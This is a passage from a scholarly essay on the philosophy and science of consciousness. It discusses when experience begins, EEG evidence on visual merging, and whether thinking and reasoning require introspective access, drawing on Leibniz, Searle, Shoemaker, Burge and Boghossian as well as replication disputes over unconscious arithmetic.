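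Cowan and Greenspahn found no difference in how quickly people responded to the midpoint and the endpoint of the spot's journey. If people first saw the spot at the end and only later acquired the experience or memory of its journey, they should have responded sooner to the endpoint. Fleming and Michel infer that people became conscious of the whole episode at once, after the brain had worked out the movement.

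Phillips replies that people might become aware of the second position and of movement at the same time, a possibility that Cowan and Greenspahn themselves discuss. People would at first experience movement without a definite path. They could use that experience to respond in the midpoint condition, and the path would be filled in afterwards. Turner, Hogendoorn and Gwilliams, in *On the speed of conscious perception*, make a related point about theories in which the brain keeps updating a timeline of recent events. On these theories, the brain updates its estimates of both the present position and the path when the second spot arrives, so they also predict equal reaction times.

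The result counts against some simple versions of each account. An Orwellian who says that people see two still spots before any movement must explain why they don't respond sooner to the endpoint than to the midpoint, and a Stalinesque theorist who says that the brain replays the journey in real time must explain why they don't respond sooner to the midpoint. Neither problem arises for the multiple drafts model, which has no inner replay of the journey.

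### Experience beyond access

The merging offsets are a harder case for Phillips. If people are conscious of the first offset before the second appears, it is unclear why they can't report it when they try. One answer, which draws on Block's distinction between phenomenal and access consciousness, is that people may experience more than they can access. Philosophers call this claim *overflow*.

The best-known evidence for overflow comes from George Sperling's 1960 experiments. Sperling briefly flashed a grid of letters. People could usually name only about four, although they said they had seen all or nearly all of them. But if a tone sounded after the letters had gone, telling them which row to report, they could name three or four letters from *any* row. Block argues that they must have experienced the specific letters in every row, since they didn't know which row they would need. Opponents,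 who treat the tone as a retro-cue, reply that people were conscious only of letters in general, in certain places, and that the details of their shapes stayed in an unconscious store until the tone came.

Sperling's participants had too many letters to remember, which gives Block a reason to distinguish what they experienced from what they could report. Sequential metacontrast provides no such reason. Michel and Doerig use the term *weak overflow* for experiences people can't report because they are distracted or their memory is full. *Strong overflow* occurs when people can't report an experience even though they look straight at the stimulus, attend to it and have nothing else to do. Anyone who claims that people experienced the separate offsets but could never access them must accept that strong overflow occurs.

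Few people will find strong overflow plausible, and it also creates a problem for some of Block's allies. The neuroscientist Victor Lamme thinks that feedback between nearby visual areas, 100 to 150 milliseconds after a stimulus, is enough for conscious vision. Part of his evidence is that a mask can disrupt this feedback and make a stimulus invisible. But if attentive people can have experiences that they sincerely deny, perhaps they experience the masked stimulus too. Lamme would then lose his reason for tying consciousness to feedback rather than to some earlier activity.

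Phillips may not need strong overflow. His use of Lachter and Durgin's results suggests that people can briefly access an early experience and then lose it. Participants in the merging experiments would then fail because they answer after the revision, when the first offset is no longer available. This view avoids positing experiences that nobody could ever report. But it requires that the second offset remove every trace of the first from an attentive person's memory, and it's reasonable to ask for evidence that there was ever a trace.

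### Two patterns in the EEG

In *Sequential neural dynamics underlie unconscious integration and conscious perception of visual stimuli*, Menétrey, Herzog and Pascucci (2026) looked for traces of the separate offsets in the brain. They recorded 18 people aged 18 to 23 with electroencephalography (EEG), using 128 scalp electrodes. Each stream lasted about 270 milliseconds. Some streams had one offset, at 0, 100 or 200 milliseconds. Others had an offset at the start and an opposite one at 100 or 200 milliseconds, or no offset. Each person completed 1,152 trials.

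The participants judged the direction of a single offset correctly 70% of the time. With two opposite offsets, their answers matched the first on 47% of trials, which was no better than guessing. The researchers trained a computer program to distinguish types of trial using voltages across the scalp. The program could detect whether there had been an offset, and the times at which it succeeded varied with the time of the offset. It relied first on activity with a strong contribution from the back of the head, then on a pattern with a stronger contribution from the parietal electrodes, higher up.

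| Trials the program distinguished | Activity it relied on | First success after the stream began |
|---|---|---|
| One offset or none | Back of the head, then parietal | 240, 330 or 370 ms, depending on when the offset appeared |
| Two opposite offsets or none | Back of the head, then parietal | 170 ms |
| One offset or two | Mainly back of the head | 300 or 340 ms |
| Correct or incorrect reports of one offset | Mainly parietal | 460 to 570 ms |

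Menétrey and colleagues interpret the first pattern as unconscious processing of the separate offsets and the second as related to the merged result that people consciously see. They found more support for this by comparing streams with a single offset at different times. People perform equally well on these streams and reportedly see the same thing, yet the first pattern differed depending on when the offset appeared. The brain therefore keeps information about this timing that people don't seem to have when they describe the stream.

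The label "unconscious" is nonetheless an assumption. The researchers start from the premise that the brain merges the offsets unconsciously and people perceive only the outcome, and they infer that activity carrying information about individual offsets must be unconscious. An Orwellian could accept every measurement and say that the first pattern accompanies a brief experience, which the second offset then removes from memory. In the published summary, the researchers write that later events altering perception suggest that conscious perception "may be preceded" by long unconscious processing. In the preprint, *Decoding unconscious events and their transition to a unified percept*, they had written "is preceded".

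Neither pattern has a settled meaning. The first resembles a brain response that many researchers regard as an early sign of conscious perception, and the second resembles one that may reflect a decision about what to report. Hand movement can't explain the second pattern, since people responded only after about 900 milliseconds, but they may already have been choosing an answer. Menétrey and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that the shift between the patterns doesn't necessarily mark the time of conscious perception. They also don't claim to distinguish felt experience from access.

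Another weakness is that a score near 50% doesn't show what people saw. Two opposite offsets might cancel out and leave a straight line, or people might see a slight offset that matches the first on some trials and the second on others. The program might then be able to tell one offset from two partly because people experienced them differently. The comparison of single offsets avoids this problem. But the offsets in this study were at most about 200 milliseconds apart, so the study didn't test the longest delays.

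Gennari and He (2026), in *Investigating the neural mechanisms underlying the temporal structure of visual awareness*, found a similar separation in a different illusion. A clearly visible target seems to vanish and return when a moving pattern surrounds it, although it never leaves the screen. Fast brain activity continued to track the target, while slow activity followed whether people said they could see it. The researchers had trained their programs on trials without a task, so the programs were less likely to be detecting a decision. This is good evidence that the brain can represent something people don't see, but it doesn't establish exactly when they stop seeing it.

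### Findings that could decide it

Turner and colleagues think that Fleming and Michel confuse the period over which the brain combines information with the time at which experience begins. The brain might make each new estimate conscious at once and then revise it, or it might revise its estimates unconsciously and make only the final one conscious. Current data fit both accounts equally well, but Turner and colleagues, unlike Dennett, expect that evidence about the brain could favour one of them.

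They also propose testing whether people can tell apart two streams that they describe in the same way. Participants could rate their confidence, or compare a stream that has one offset with a stream in which two offsets combine to give the same result. A similar test has worked with an illusion in which sounds make people report an extra flash. Observers could tell the illusory flash from a real one, though researchers had assumed the two looked alike. If people could reliably tell the two streams apart, some information about the separate offsets would have reached their conscious judgment. Fleming and Michel could then no longer treat the merged stream as the only thing people experienced.

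A speeded version would be riskier for Phillips. If people can briefly access the first offset, they should be able to report its direction when they respond very quickly, even if an opposite offset follows. If their responses remained at chance, he would have to accept strong overflow or give up the early experience. Above-chance responses would be weaker evidence for his view, because his opponents would again attribute them to unconscious vision, unless people could also show that they knew when their fast answers were right.

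Researchers recording brain activity could start with undisputed cases, in which two offsets are far enough apart that people report both. They could look for activity that accompanies each reported offset, preferably in trials where nobody has to answer, and then look for it when the offsets merge. If it occurred once for each offset, that would favour an early experience and later forgetting, whereas a single occurrence after the second offset would favour Fleming and Michel's view. Dennett could object that activity which marks experience over a second might not mark it over a fifth of a second. The objection would be weaker if the same activity predicted what people could report, remember and do across many intervals.

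Such activity could also count against Dennett's claim that no exact moment exists. If it began abruptly, at the same time for a stimulus's movement, colour and position, and people could not deliberately use any of this information until it did, it would not be arbitrary to say that the experience began then. However, Phillips cites evidence that people detect a target, and especially its motion, sooner than they can identify its features, and that they identify different features at different speeds. It therefore seems unlikely that the woman's experience of everything she sees begins at a single moment, although her experience of the bus's movement and her experience of its colour might each begin at an exact moment.

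## Whether every thought must be able to become conscious

Almost everyone in the dispute about timing accepts that the brain does a great deal of work that nobody experiences, but this leaves open whether any of that work is thinking. The requirement claim, that thinking requires introspective access to one's own thoughts, implies that none of it is. Descartes and Locke held the oldest form of the claim, that nobody can have a thought without being aware of it at the time. The German philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz argued that nobody could be aware of every thought they have.

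### Leibniz's regress

Leibniz's *New Essays on Human Understanding* is a dialogue between Philalethes, who speaks for Locke, and Theophilus, who speaks for Leibniz. In the modernised text on Early Modern Texts, Philalethes finds it hard to conceive of anything thinking without being conscious of it. Theophilus answers that we can't reflect explicitly on all our thoughts, because the mind would then have to "reflect on each reflection, ad infinitum".

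Locke faces this regress if perceiving that one perceives takes a second perception. If the woman at the window can't think that her bus is late without a second thought about that thought, the second thought needs a third, and so on without end.

Leibniz believed that infinitely many small, confused sensations occur in us even in dreamless sleep, so he could hardly object to the infinity alone. He objected that a mind with this much reflecting to do could never move on to anything new. The woman does move on from the bus to her umbrella, so some of her thoughts must occur without a further thought about them.

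This refutes the view that every thought needs a separate, explicit thought about it. It doesn't refute the weaker view that the woman must be *able* to reflect on each of her thoughts, since she needn't use that ability. It also doesn't refute the American philosopher David Rosenthal's view that a thought is conscious when its thinker has a second, usually unconscious, thought about it. Rosenthal stops the regress by accepting unconscious thoughts, which Descartes and Locke rejected.

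Leibniz also offered evidence for perceptions that people don't notice. Those who live near a watermill stop noticing its sound, and he believed that tiny impressions he was unaware of often made him turn one way rather than another. He added that anything noticeable must consist of parts that aren't, so a perception we barely notice must have built up from weaker ones. This last conclusion doesn't follow, because the early stages might be activity in the ear and brain that doesn't yet amount to perceiving anything. His comparison of unnoticed perceptions to particles too small to see is more convincing. We accept such particles because they explain what we can observe, and we can accept unconscious thoughts if they do the same.

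### Brentano's tone

In *Psychology from an Empirical Standpoint* (1874), the philosopher Franz Brentano agreed that a separate awareness of every mental act would lead to a regress, but he still held that all mental acts are conscious. He argued that when someone hears a tone, her hearing is directed mainly at the tone and incidentally at itself. On his view, this single act has both objects, so she doesn't need a second act to be aware of her hearing, and the regress doesn't start.

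Brentano agreed with Descartes that we are aware of all our mental states, but he denied that this awareness is a kind of observation. In his view, someone listening to a tone attends to the tone and can't turn her attention to her own hearing while she listens. Someone who tries to observe her own anger finds that it has already begun to cool.

Brentano's answer stops the regress, but it gives no reason to think that every thought includes awareness of itself, as he knew. He saw no more contradiction in an "unconscious consciousness" than in an act of seeing that nobody sees. He rejected unconscious mental acts because he found every argument for them wanting, so better evidence could overturn his position. His position also leaves the same gap as Descartes's, since awareness of each thought needn't reveal how one led to the next.

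### Searle's connection principle

The American philosopher John Searle gave up the demand for actual awareness and kept a demand for possible consciousness. Searle (1990), in *Consciousness, explanatory inversion, and cognitive science*, called this the connection principle: every unconscious state that is about something must be accessible to consciousness in principle. Philosophers call this "aboutness" intentionality. The fullest version of the argument, from Searle, in *The Rediscovery of the Mind*, has seven steps:

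1. Some things have real intentionality and others only behave as if they did. Water flows downhill as if it were trying to reach the bottom, but it isn't trying to do anything. Only real intentionality is mental.
2. Unconscious beliefs and desires have real intentionality. We speak literally when we say that a sleeping man believes that Denver is the capital of Colorado.
3. Every state with real intentionality presents its object under some aspects and not others. A man can want water without wanting H₂O, although they are the same stuff. Searle calls this the state's *aspectual shape*.
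4. Facts about behaviour or neurons, described as such, can't constitute an aspectual shape. Anyone who looks for water is also looking for H₂O. Even with a perfect brain scanner, we would have to infer from the neurons which of the two the man wanted.
5. While a mental state is unconscious, nothing exists except neurons and what they are doing.
6. So an unconscious state can have an aspectual shape only in the sense that it could be a conscious thought with that shape.
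7. So an unconscious mental state is a feature of the brain that can cause conscious thoughts, although injury or repression may prevent it from doing so.

Searle compares such a state to a bottle of poison on a shelf, which is still poison when nobody is drinking it. The woman's belief that rain soaks coats passes the test, because her brain can produce the conscious thought. The fatty insulation around her nerve fibres fails the test, although it helps her to think. Rules of grammar also fail if linguists are right that speakers follow them and can never become conscious of them. On Searle's view, speakers then have only neurons that work *as if* they followed the rules, and much of cognitive science describes mental states that don't exist.

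None of this relies on an inner theatre. Searle criticises Freud for treating consciousness as a flashlight that we shine on furniture in a dark attic. Someone who sees a bicycle can distinguish the bicycle from her seeing it, but she can't separate a conscious thought from her thinking it. Searle also told his critics that people know their own conscious states rather imperfectly. The connection principle therefore requires less than the requirement claim does. It requires that a thought be able to become conscious, but not that its thinker be good at introspection or know how one thought led to another.

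### Replies from cognitive science

Kriegel (2003), in *Is Intentionality Dependent upon Consciousness?*, identifies the weak point in Searle's claim that unconscious states have no aspectual shape of their own. Many philosophers hope to explain intentionality through natural relations between neurons and things outside the head. For example, rabbits cause some neurons to fire, and those neurons may have evolved to detect rabbits. Searle replies that the same relations hold between the neurons and "undetached rabbit parts", so they can't determine whether a belief is about rabbits or rabbit parts. But he doesn't explain how a *conscious* thought can be about rabbits. Kriegel presents him with a dilemma. If some natural relation explains it, that relation could also determine what an unconscious belief is about, and if none does, Searle has to appeal to something supernatural. Searle could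 answer that consciousness is itself the natural property that determines what a thought is about, and that unconscious beliefs lack it. That would escape the dilemma, but it wouldn't explain how consciousness does this, which is the most important point in his argument.

Ned Block attacked the words "in principle". Searle had imagined people who have the brain state that goes with wanting water, but who can't become conscious of the desire because of how their brains are built. He said that their desire is still conscious in principle, since the state could produce the conscious desire if nothing prevented it. Block applied this to grammar. Many English speakers pronounce the "ng" differently in "finger" and "singer". If they are told that "to bling" means to look under tables, they pronounce "blinger" like "singer", so they haven't just memorised a list of words. Block imagined other people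 who are conscious of using a rule for this, and whose brains are in the same state as ours when they use it. By Searle's reasoning, our rule is also conscious in principle and something is preventing us from becoming conscious of it, so his principle doesn't exclude anything that linguists want to say.

In *What Is The Connection Principle?*, Fodor and Lepore look for a version of Searle's principle that is plausible and also conflicts with cognitive science, and they don't find one. If the principle means that someone could consciously have a thought with the same content, linguists will agree, since their work involves consciously thinking about rules of grammar. If it means that the same unconscious event could have been conscious, it may be false. When a word is on the tip of someone's tongue, her guesses about its first letter and number of syllables are better than chance. Her unconscious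 representation of the word has quite different effects from consciously remembering it. If a mental state's effects help to determine what kind of state it is, perhaps the event that left the word on the tip of her tongue could not have been conscious. Fodor and Lepore accept that this objection is technical, but Searle's principle is largely a claim about what *could* be conscious, so he needs to answer it.

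An objection about causes is more damaging, because it turns one part of Searle's argument against another. The woman takes her coat off the hook because she believes that rain will soak her jacket, though she never consciously thinks so. Searle insists in step 2 that we mean this literally, since otherwise the belief would explain nothing. But by step 7, only neurons are at work when she reaches for the coat, and the belief's aspectual shape exists only in a conscious thought that she doesn't have. *Searle's unconscious mind* (2000) concludes that unconscious states, as Searle describes them, lack the aspectual shape they would need to explain behaviour, and Prata argues similarly in *A teoria disposicional de Searle e o problema da causação mental inconsciente*. González-Castán (1999), in *The Connection Principle and the Classificatory Scheme of Reality*, asks why we should call the neurons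 mental at all, since nobody calls a seed an unconscious tree even though it can produce a tree.

### Phenomenal intentionality and belief

Other philosophers argue that consciousness is the source of intentionality without relying on Searle's seven steps. Terence Horgan and John Tienson argued in 2002 that what it is like to have a conscious thought at least partly fixes what the thought is about. They called this *phenomenal intentionality*. In Galen Strawson's best-known example, Jack, who speaks only English, and Jacques, who speaks only French, both listen to the news in French. They hear much the same sounds, but only Jacques has the experience of understanding them. Critics reply that the two men may differ only in the images and feelings the broadcast sets off.

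Declan Smithies starts from the reasons people have for their beliefs. In *The Epistemic Role of Consciousness* (2019), he argues that to believe something is to be disposed to judge it consciously, and that anyone who believes something is in a position to know by introspection that she believes it. The belief that rain soaks coats gives the woman a reason to expect a wet jacket, but the rules of grammar in her brain give her no reason to believe anything, even if they represent facts about English. Smithies thinks this is because she can't reflect on them.

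These views treat unconscious states quite differently:

| | The woman's belief about coats while she is asleep | Rules of grammar she can't bring to mind |
|---|---|---|
| Searle | Mental, because her brain can produce the conscious thought | Not mental, only neurons that work as if they followed rules |
| Horgan and Tienson | Gets its content from its connections with conscious thoughts | Any content would have to come from such connections |
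| Strawson | Strictly about nothing, but disposes her to have thoughts that are about coats | About nothing |
| Smithies | A belief, because she is disposed to judge it consciously | May represent facts, but aren't beliefs and give her no reasons |

Strawson avoids the problem of how neurons can have an aspectual shape, but he has to say that a sleeping woman has no states that are about coats. Most people would find this harder to accept than unconscious thought. Smithies's position is the most useful to a defender of the requirement claim, because it explains why access should matter. It has trouble with people whose behaviour conflicts with their judgments. Suppose a teacher sincerely judges that girls and boys are equally good at physics, but always gives girls lower marks for the same work. Smithies can say that the teacher believes what he judges, and that some state other than a belief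 affects his marking. Yet that state explains the marks just as a belief would. Even if Smithies is right about beliefs, someone could know all her beliefs and not know how she got from one to another. It is a further question about reasoning whether she must at least take one belief to support the next.

A single clear case of thinking without awareness would refute Descartes and Locke's view, but the weaker views are hard to test because a defender can say of almost any unconscious thought that it could have been conscious.

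### Blindsight

In 1974, Lawrence Weiskrantz and colleagues described a patient known as DB, who had lost sight in half of his visual field after surgeons removed part of his visual cortex. DB said he saw nothing there. But when the researchers made him guess, he pointed to spots of light and told an X from an O correctly much more often than he would have by chance, which surprised him. In 2008, Beatrice de Gelder and colleagues reported that a patient known as TN, who had lost the visual cortex on both sides of his brain to strokes, walked down a corridor full of obstacles without touching any.

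Most psychologists took such patients to perceive things unconsciously. Ian Phillips thinks they may have poor conscious vision and be very cautious about calling it seeing. Signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing such experiments, shows how this could happen. It separates a person's sensitivity to a stimulus, written *d′*, from the amount of evidence she needs before she says "yes":

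*d′* = *z*(proportion of "yes" answers when there is a light) − *z*(proportion of "yes" answers when there isn't)

Here *z* turns a proportion into a distance along a bell curve. Suppose, for illustration, that a patient says "yes" on 16% of trials with a light and 2% of trials without one. The *z* values are about −1 and −2, so *d′* is about 1. She denies seeing 84% of the lights. But if a light appears in one of two intervals and she has to choose which, the theory predicts that she will be right about 76% of the time. She would seem to have unconscious vision, although both results come from the same weak signal.

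Some evidence fits this explanation. When Morten Overgaard and colleagues gave a patient a four-point scale of clarity instead of a yes-or-no question, the patient's accuracy rose with the reported clarity. Matthias Michel and Hakwan Lau replied that a high threshold for saying "yes" may reflect a real loss of awareness, not just caution about words. They also argued that some patients are much less aware of stimuli than their sensitivity would suggest. Phillips's case against unconscious perception goes beyond blindsight. In his debate with Block, he accepts for the sake of argument that we perceive something only if the information is available to us as whole agents, but he denies that any experiment has shown such information to be unconscious.

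Whether blindsight is unconscious perception is still disputed, but the dispute has limited bearing on whether every thought must be able to become conscious. If blindsight is unconscious perception, patients detect where a light is or what shape it has. They don't use one thought as a premise for another, and they usually act on what they detect only when someone tells them to guess. Searle can also accept that blindsight is unconscious perception, because he thinks it involves a state that could become conscious if something weren't blocking it.

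### Sums that nobody saw

Unconscious arithmetic would be a much better counterexample, since a sum with several steps is a clear case of reasoning. *Reading and doing arithmetic nonconsciously* (Sklar, Levy and colleagues, 2012) reported that people could do such sums unconsciously. The experiments used continuous flash suppression, a method in which rapidly changing patterns shown to one eye keep people from seeing a faint, still image shown to the other. The image was a problem such as "9 − 3 − 4 =", shown for up to two seconds. Participants then saw a number and said it aloud, and they were faster when it was the answer to the hidden subtraction, in this case 2. Hidden additions had no significant effect, which was odd because additions are easier.

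Ran Hassin, the senior author, later proposed that people can do unconsciously anything they can do consciously. Eriksson, Fontan and Pedale (2020) place this view at one extreme of the field in *Make the Unconscious Explicit to Boost the Science of Consciousness*.

The evidence soon looked weaker. Pieter Moors and Guido Hesselmann reanalysed the data and found less support than they had expected, as Retraction Watch's *Can we do math unconsciously?* (2017) reports. One of the main experiments had only 16 participants in the analysis. Moors and Hesselmann reproduced the subtraction result with the original test. But when they used a method that also allows for differences among the target numbers, a model with an effect of the hidden answer did little better than one without. When they combined subtraction and addition, the best model had no such effect. They also found no sign of a pattern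 common in experiments on number, in which a hidden 2 would speed people up more for a visible 3 than for a visible 7, because 3 is closer.

Karpinski and colleagues first reported that they had replicated Sklar's experiment, but retracted the report because of an error in the template that averaged their raw data. According to the retraction notice, the corrected data gave no evidence of unconscious arithmetic. The team later published *A direct replication*, with 94 participants, and reported unconscious subtraction. FORRT's *Reading and doing arithmetic nonconsciously*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists this result as a success but includes the team's statement that the effect is weak. The retraction notice and the later paper are hard to reconcile, and together they give Sklar's finding little support.

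A related finding has failed more clearly. François Ric and Dominique Muller reported in 2012 that people could even follow an unseen instruction to add. The word "add" flashed up too briefly to see, followed by two unseen digits such as 2 and 3. People then responded faster to a visible 5, but not when the hidden instruction was merely to represent the digits. To do this unconsciously, they would have had to read the instruction, remember it, apply it to the digits and keep the answer for more than a second. Ric and Muller checked that the digits were invisible by asking people which of 25 possible pairs they had just been shown, but someone could see one digit clearly and still fail that test.

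In *No Evidence for Unconscious Initiation and Following of Arithmetic Rules*, Tal and Mudrik (2024) repeated the experiment with three times as many trials and better tests of visibility. They published their plan and had other researchers review it before collecting data. They tested 269 people in the first experiment to obtain 126 usable participants, which gave them a 95% chance of detecting an effect of the size they were looking for. They found no effect in that experiment or in a second one that followed the original procedure more closely.

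The analysis of the first experiment excluded more than half of the participants, 74 of them because they scored above chance on a test of whether they could see the hidden words or digits. Tal and Mudrik got the same result when they put back everyone except those 74. But Micher, Mazenko and Lamy (2024), in *Unconscious Processing Contaminates Objective Measures of Conscious Perception*, argue that unconscious processing can itself raise people's scores on such tests above chance. If so, the analysis may have left out some of the people whose unconscious processing was strongest. This is a reason to be cautious about the failure to replicate, but it doesn't show that the original result was right.

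Simpler effects have held up better. Tal and Mudrik mention an experiment by Jérôme Sackur and Stanislas Dehaene in which people were shown a hidden digit and had either to add or subtract 2 or to compare a number with 5. People could apparently do a single operation unconsciously, but they couldn't use the result of one operation in the next. Workspace theory would predict this, since on that theory a result has to enter the workspace before another process can use it. So far, the experiments support single unconscious steps much better than they support unconscious chains of reasoning.

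Even if chains of reasoning from hidden digits turned out to be impossible, that would not show that Descartes and Locke were right. Experiments with hidden digits test only whether reasoning can start from something a person never saw. Even when people see the digits, they can't tell by introspection whether they counted or remembered the answer.

### Choosing a car while solving anagrams

The Dutch psychologist Ap Dijksterhuis tested a more everyday idea, that people solve hard problems by thinking about something else. In an experiment he and his colleagues published in *Science* in 2006, participants read about four imaginary cars. Three-quarters of the best car's features were good, compared with half for two others and a quarter for the worst. Some participants then thought about the cars for four minutes, while others solved anagrams. With four features per car, those who had thought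 about the cars chose slightly better. With twelve, about 60% of the anagram solvers chose the best car, compared with about a quarter of those who had thought about the cars. Dijksterhuis concluded that unconscious thought can weigh more information than conscious thought.

Even if the difference were real, it wouldn't prove that anyone was thinking unconsciously about cars. Lassiter and colleagues (2009) suggested that people form an impression of each car as they read about it. Those who solve anagrams rely on that impression, while those who deliberate try to rebuild their opinion from the features they remember, and may do worse.

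There is now no good evidence that people make better choices after a few minutes of distraction than after a few minutes of thought. In *On making the right choice*, Nieuwenstein and colleagues (2015) repeated the experiment with 399 participants, under the conditions that earlier research had suggested were best for producing the effect. Participants who were distracted did no better than those who deliberated. The team also pooled the results of earlier experiments and found the benefit only in studies too small to measure it reliably. An earlier meta-analysis by Dijksterhuis's own group had found a modest benefit, but when small studies find an effect and large ones don't, it usually means that journals have published positive results that arose by chance.

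### Agreement about methods

Sceptics and believers have tried to agree on how to run such experiments. *Studying unconscious processing* (Stockart, Schreiber and colleagues, 2025, *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*) makes ten recommendations for designing experiments, analysing data and reporting results, and lists nine issues the group couldn't settle. The group, which included Hesselmann, held a range of theoretical views.

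A stricter test of visibility and more trials were enough to remove a remarkable finding in Tal and Mudrik's study, which shows why better methods matter. But *Zero awareness remains problematic*, a commentary on the recommendations, argues that several of them won't make results less ambiguous and are too vague to put into practice. In *Better methods won't achieve consensus in consciousness science*, Phillips welcomes most of them but expects the disagreement to continue even after everyone adopts them. Blindsight supports his prediction, because he and his critics can agree on every answer a patient gives and on how to calculate *d′*, and still disagree about whether a patient who says "no" saw nothing or saw something too faint to mention.

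## Whether reasoning requires a grasp of one's own reasons

Some philosophers accept that people can think without noticing it, but hold that *reasoning* requires some grasp of why one is drawing a conclusion. Without that grasp, on this view, one thought may follow another but isn't a conclusion drawn from it. This is more modest than Searle's principle that every thought must be able to become conscious, because it applies only to reasoning.

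The best-known arguments for views of this kind come from Shoemaker and Burge, who tie rationality to self-knowledge, and from the philosopher Paul Boghossian, whose argument concerns what it takes to draw a conclusion.

### George, who can't introspect

Shoemaker imagines a rational creature, George, who has no introspective access to his beliefs. George is *self-blind*: he can find out what he believes only from the kind of evidence other people have, such as his own behaviour. He avoids absurd remarks like "it's raining, but I don't believe that it is". According to MIT OpenCourseWare (2015) lecture notes, he also realises that he should give the same answer to "is it raining?" and "do you believe that it's raining?" Nothing then distinguishes him from the rest of us, so Shoemaker concludes that there couldn't be a rational but self-blind person.

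Shoemaker argues against the idea that introspection is an inner sense. A woman can lose her sight and remain rational, so if introspection worked like sight, she could lose that too and remain rational, as George supposedly has. Shoemaker therefore denies that the woman at the window first believes that it's raining and then detects her belief. If she is rational and has the concept of belief, believing that it's raining already involves believing that she believes it. Parrott (2017), in *Self-Blindness and Self-Knowledge*, quotes a later version in which the belief about her belief contains the original one "as an essential part". On this account, her belief and her knowledge of it aren't separate in the way a screen and a spectator are.

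A self-blind man like George may be possible, because he can answer whether he believes it is raining by checking the weather. This arguably gives him knowledge of his belief without introspection. *Shoemaker, Self-Blindness and Moore's Paradox* (2003) makes a related objection, that Shoemaker conflates introspective awareness with self-knowledge. Shoemaker also thought that self-blind creatures would often fail to get help from others. According to Winokur (2022), Charles Siewert replied that social animals might show their attitudes clearly enough to cooperate without representing their own minds.

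Another of Shoemaker's arguments in the MIT OpenCourseWare (2015) notes is more directly about reasoning. Rational people change their beliefs to remove inconsistencies, and he argues that they can't do this rationally without knowing what they believe. He answers the objection that the brain could do this automatically by arguing that people also take deliberate steps, such as running another experiment, which make sense only if they know that their beliefs conflict.

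Fricke, in *Reasoning and Self-Knowledge*, argues that people can see that there is a problem without being aware that they believe inconsistent things. This seems right in simple cases. Suppose a woman believes that her bus always comes by ten past, that it is now quarter past, and that the bus hasn't come. She can notice that these can't all be true, and check the timetable, while thinking only about the bus and the time.

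### Reviewing one's reasons

Burge starts from *critical reasoning*, in which people assess their reasons as reasons. Suppose the woman has decided to wait ten minutes because of the forecast, and now asks herself whether the forecast was a good reason. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Problem with Critical Reasoning* points out, she can't assess her reason until she knows what it was.

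Burge adds that someone reviewing her reasons for a decision must have a right to rely on her judgments about her own thoughts. The review can make her decision more reasonable, which would be impossible without that right. Burge calls it an *entitlement*, and the person doesn't need an argument to have it.

If self-knowledge were like watching a screen, a person could make the same kinds of mistake about her thoughts as about the street outside. She might look carefully at a wet street and wrongly conclude that it had rained, when a film crew had hosed it down. Burge calls this kind of mistake a brute error. According to *Burge on our privileged access to the external world*, he holds that introspective judgments are immune to brute error, and must be to play their part in critical reasoning. Gertler (2018), in *Self-Knowledge and Rational Agency*, defends the rival view that self-knowledge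 rests on empirical grounds. Burge and others object that this view makes people "mere observers of a passing cognitive show".

Burge's conclusion is hard to deny for critical reasoning, partly because he defines critical reasoning as involving awareness of one's reasons. The conclusion doesn't cover the woman when she sees drops on the glass and concludes at once that she needs her umbrella. His clearest examples of secure self-knowledge are of little use to a critical reasoner. "I am thinking that the bus is late" is true whenever anyone thinks it, but a reasoner can know this without knowing why she thinks the bus is late. A right to rely on a judgment also doesn't guarantee that the judgment is true, and people in experiments have sincerely given false explanations of their own choices.

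### Inference and association

Boghossian's claim also covers quick, everyday reasoning. In *What is inference?* (2012), he gives the example of someone who wakes up, remembers that it rained in the night, concludes that the streets are wet, and chooses his shoes accordingly. He contrasts this with a depressive who, whenever he thinks he is having fun, goes on to think that there is so much suffering in the world.

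In both cases, one thought causes another because of what the first is about, but the depressive isn't inferring anything. People often infer things from premises that don't support them, so the fact that his first thought doesn't support his second can't explain this. Boghossian (2019), in *Inference, Agency, and Responsibility*, concludes that the depressive doesn't *take* his enjoyment to support the thought about suffering. Boghossian's **taking condition** is that anyone who infers must take her premises to support her conclusion, and must draw the conclusion for that reason.

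Taking the rain to support the conclusion that the streets are wet seems to be a view about rain and streets, so someone could apparently satisfy the condition without thinking about her own mind. Boghossian comes closer to the requirement claim when he says that a person who reasons "is either aware, or can become aware," of why she is moving from some beliefs to others.

But Boghossian doesn't think a reasoner can settle by introspection whether she took her premises to support her conclusion. He accepts that in quick inferences people usually notice only two judgments, one after the other, but replies that the way our mental life feels is "often useless as a guide" to what it contains. He thinks we should still believe that people take their premises to support their conclusions, because this explains how they can be responsible for their reasoning. He therefore defends a version of the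 requirement claim while giving up much of the access claim.

Reasoning from more than one premise requires bringing the premises together. If one part of a divided mind thought that it had rained, and another part thought that rain makes streets wet, nobody would be in a position to conclude that the streets were wet. In *The Space of Reasons as Self-Consciousness*, Eric Marcus argues that thinking the premises together means attributing both thoughts to the same self. This would make self-consciousness necessary for any reasoning from more than one premise. But two premises might also come together because the same brain process uses both, without anyone attributing them to a self.

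### What the Tortoise wouldn't accept

The taking condition runs into a problem that Lewis Carroll, the author of the Alice books, described in 1895. Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, has the two characters discuss a short argument from Euclid:

- (A) Things equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- (B) The two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- (Z) So the two sides of this triangle are equal to each other.

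The Tortoise accepts A and B but not Z, and challenges Achilles to force him to accept Z by logic. Achilles points out that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise asks him to write this down as a further premise, C, and accepts it, but still doesn't accept Z, because he hasn't accepted that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. That becomes D, and the same thing happens with E. When the narrator returns some months later, Achilles has written down about a thousand steps, with several million to come. Abeles and Moktefi (2017) note in their introduction to *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* that the piece received no reply in Carroll's lifetime, though philosophers of logic now regard it as a classic.

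The Tortoise treats the step from premises to conclusion as one more thing to believe. However many beliefs a reasoner adds, she still has to take the step. The same regress arises if taking is a belief. Suppose the woman believes that it rained, and also believes that the rain supports the conclusion that the streets are wet. If she needs the second belief as a premise, the taking condition requires her to take both premises together to support her conclusion. That requires a third belief, and so on. Every inference then needs another premise before it can begin, as every thought in Leibniz's regress needed another thought about it.

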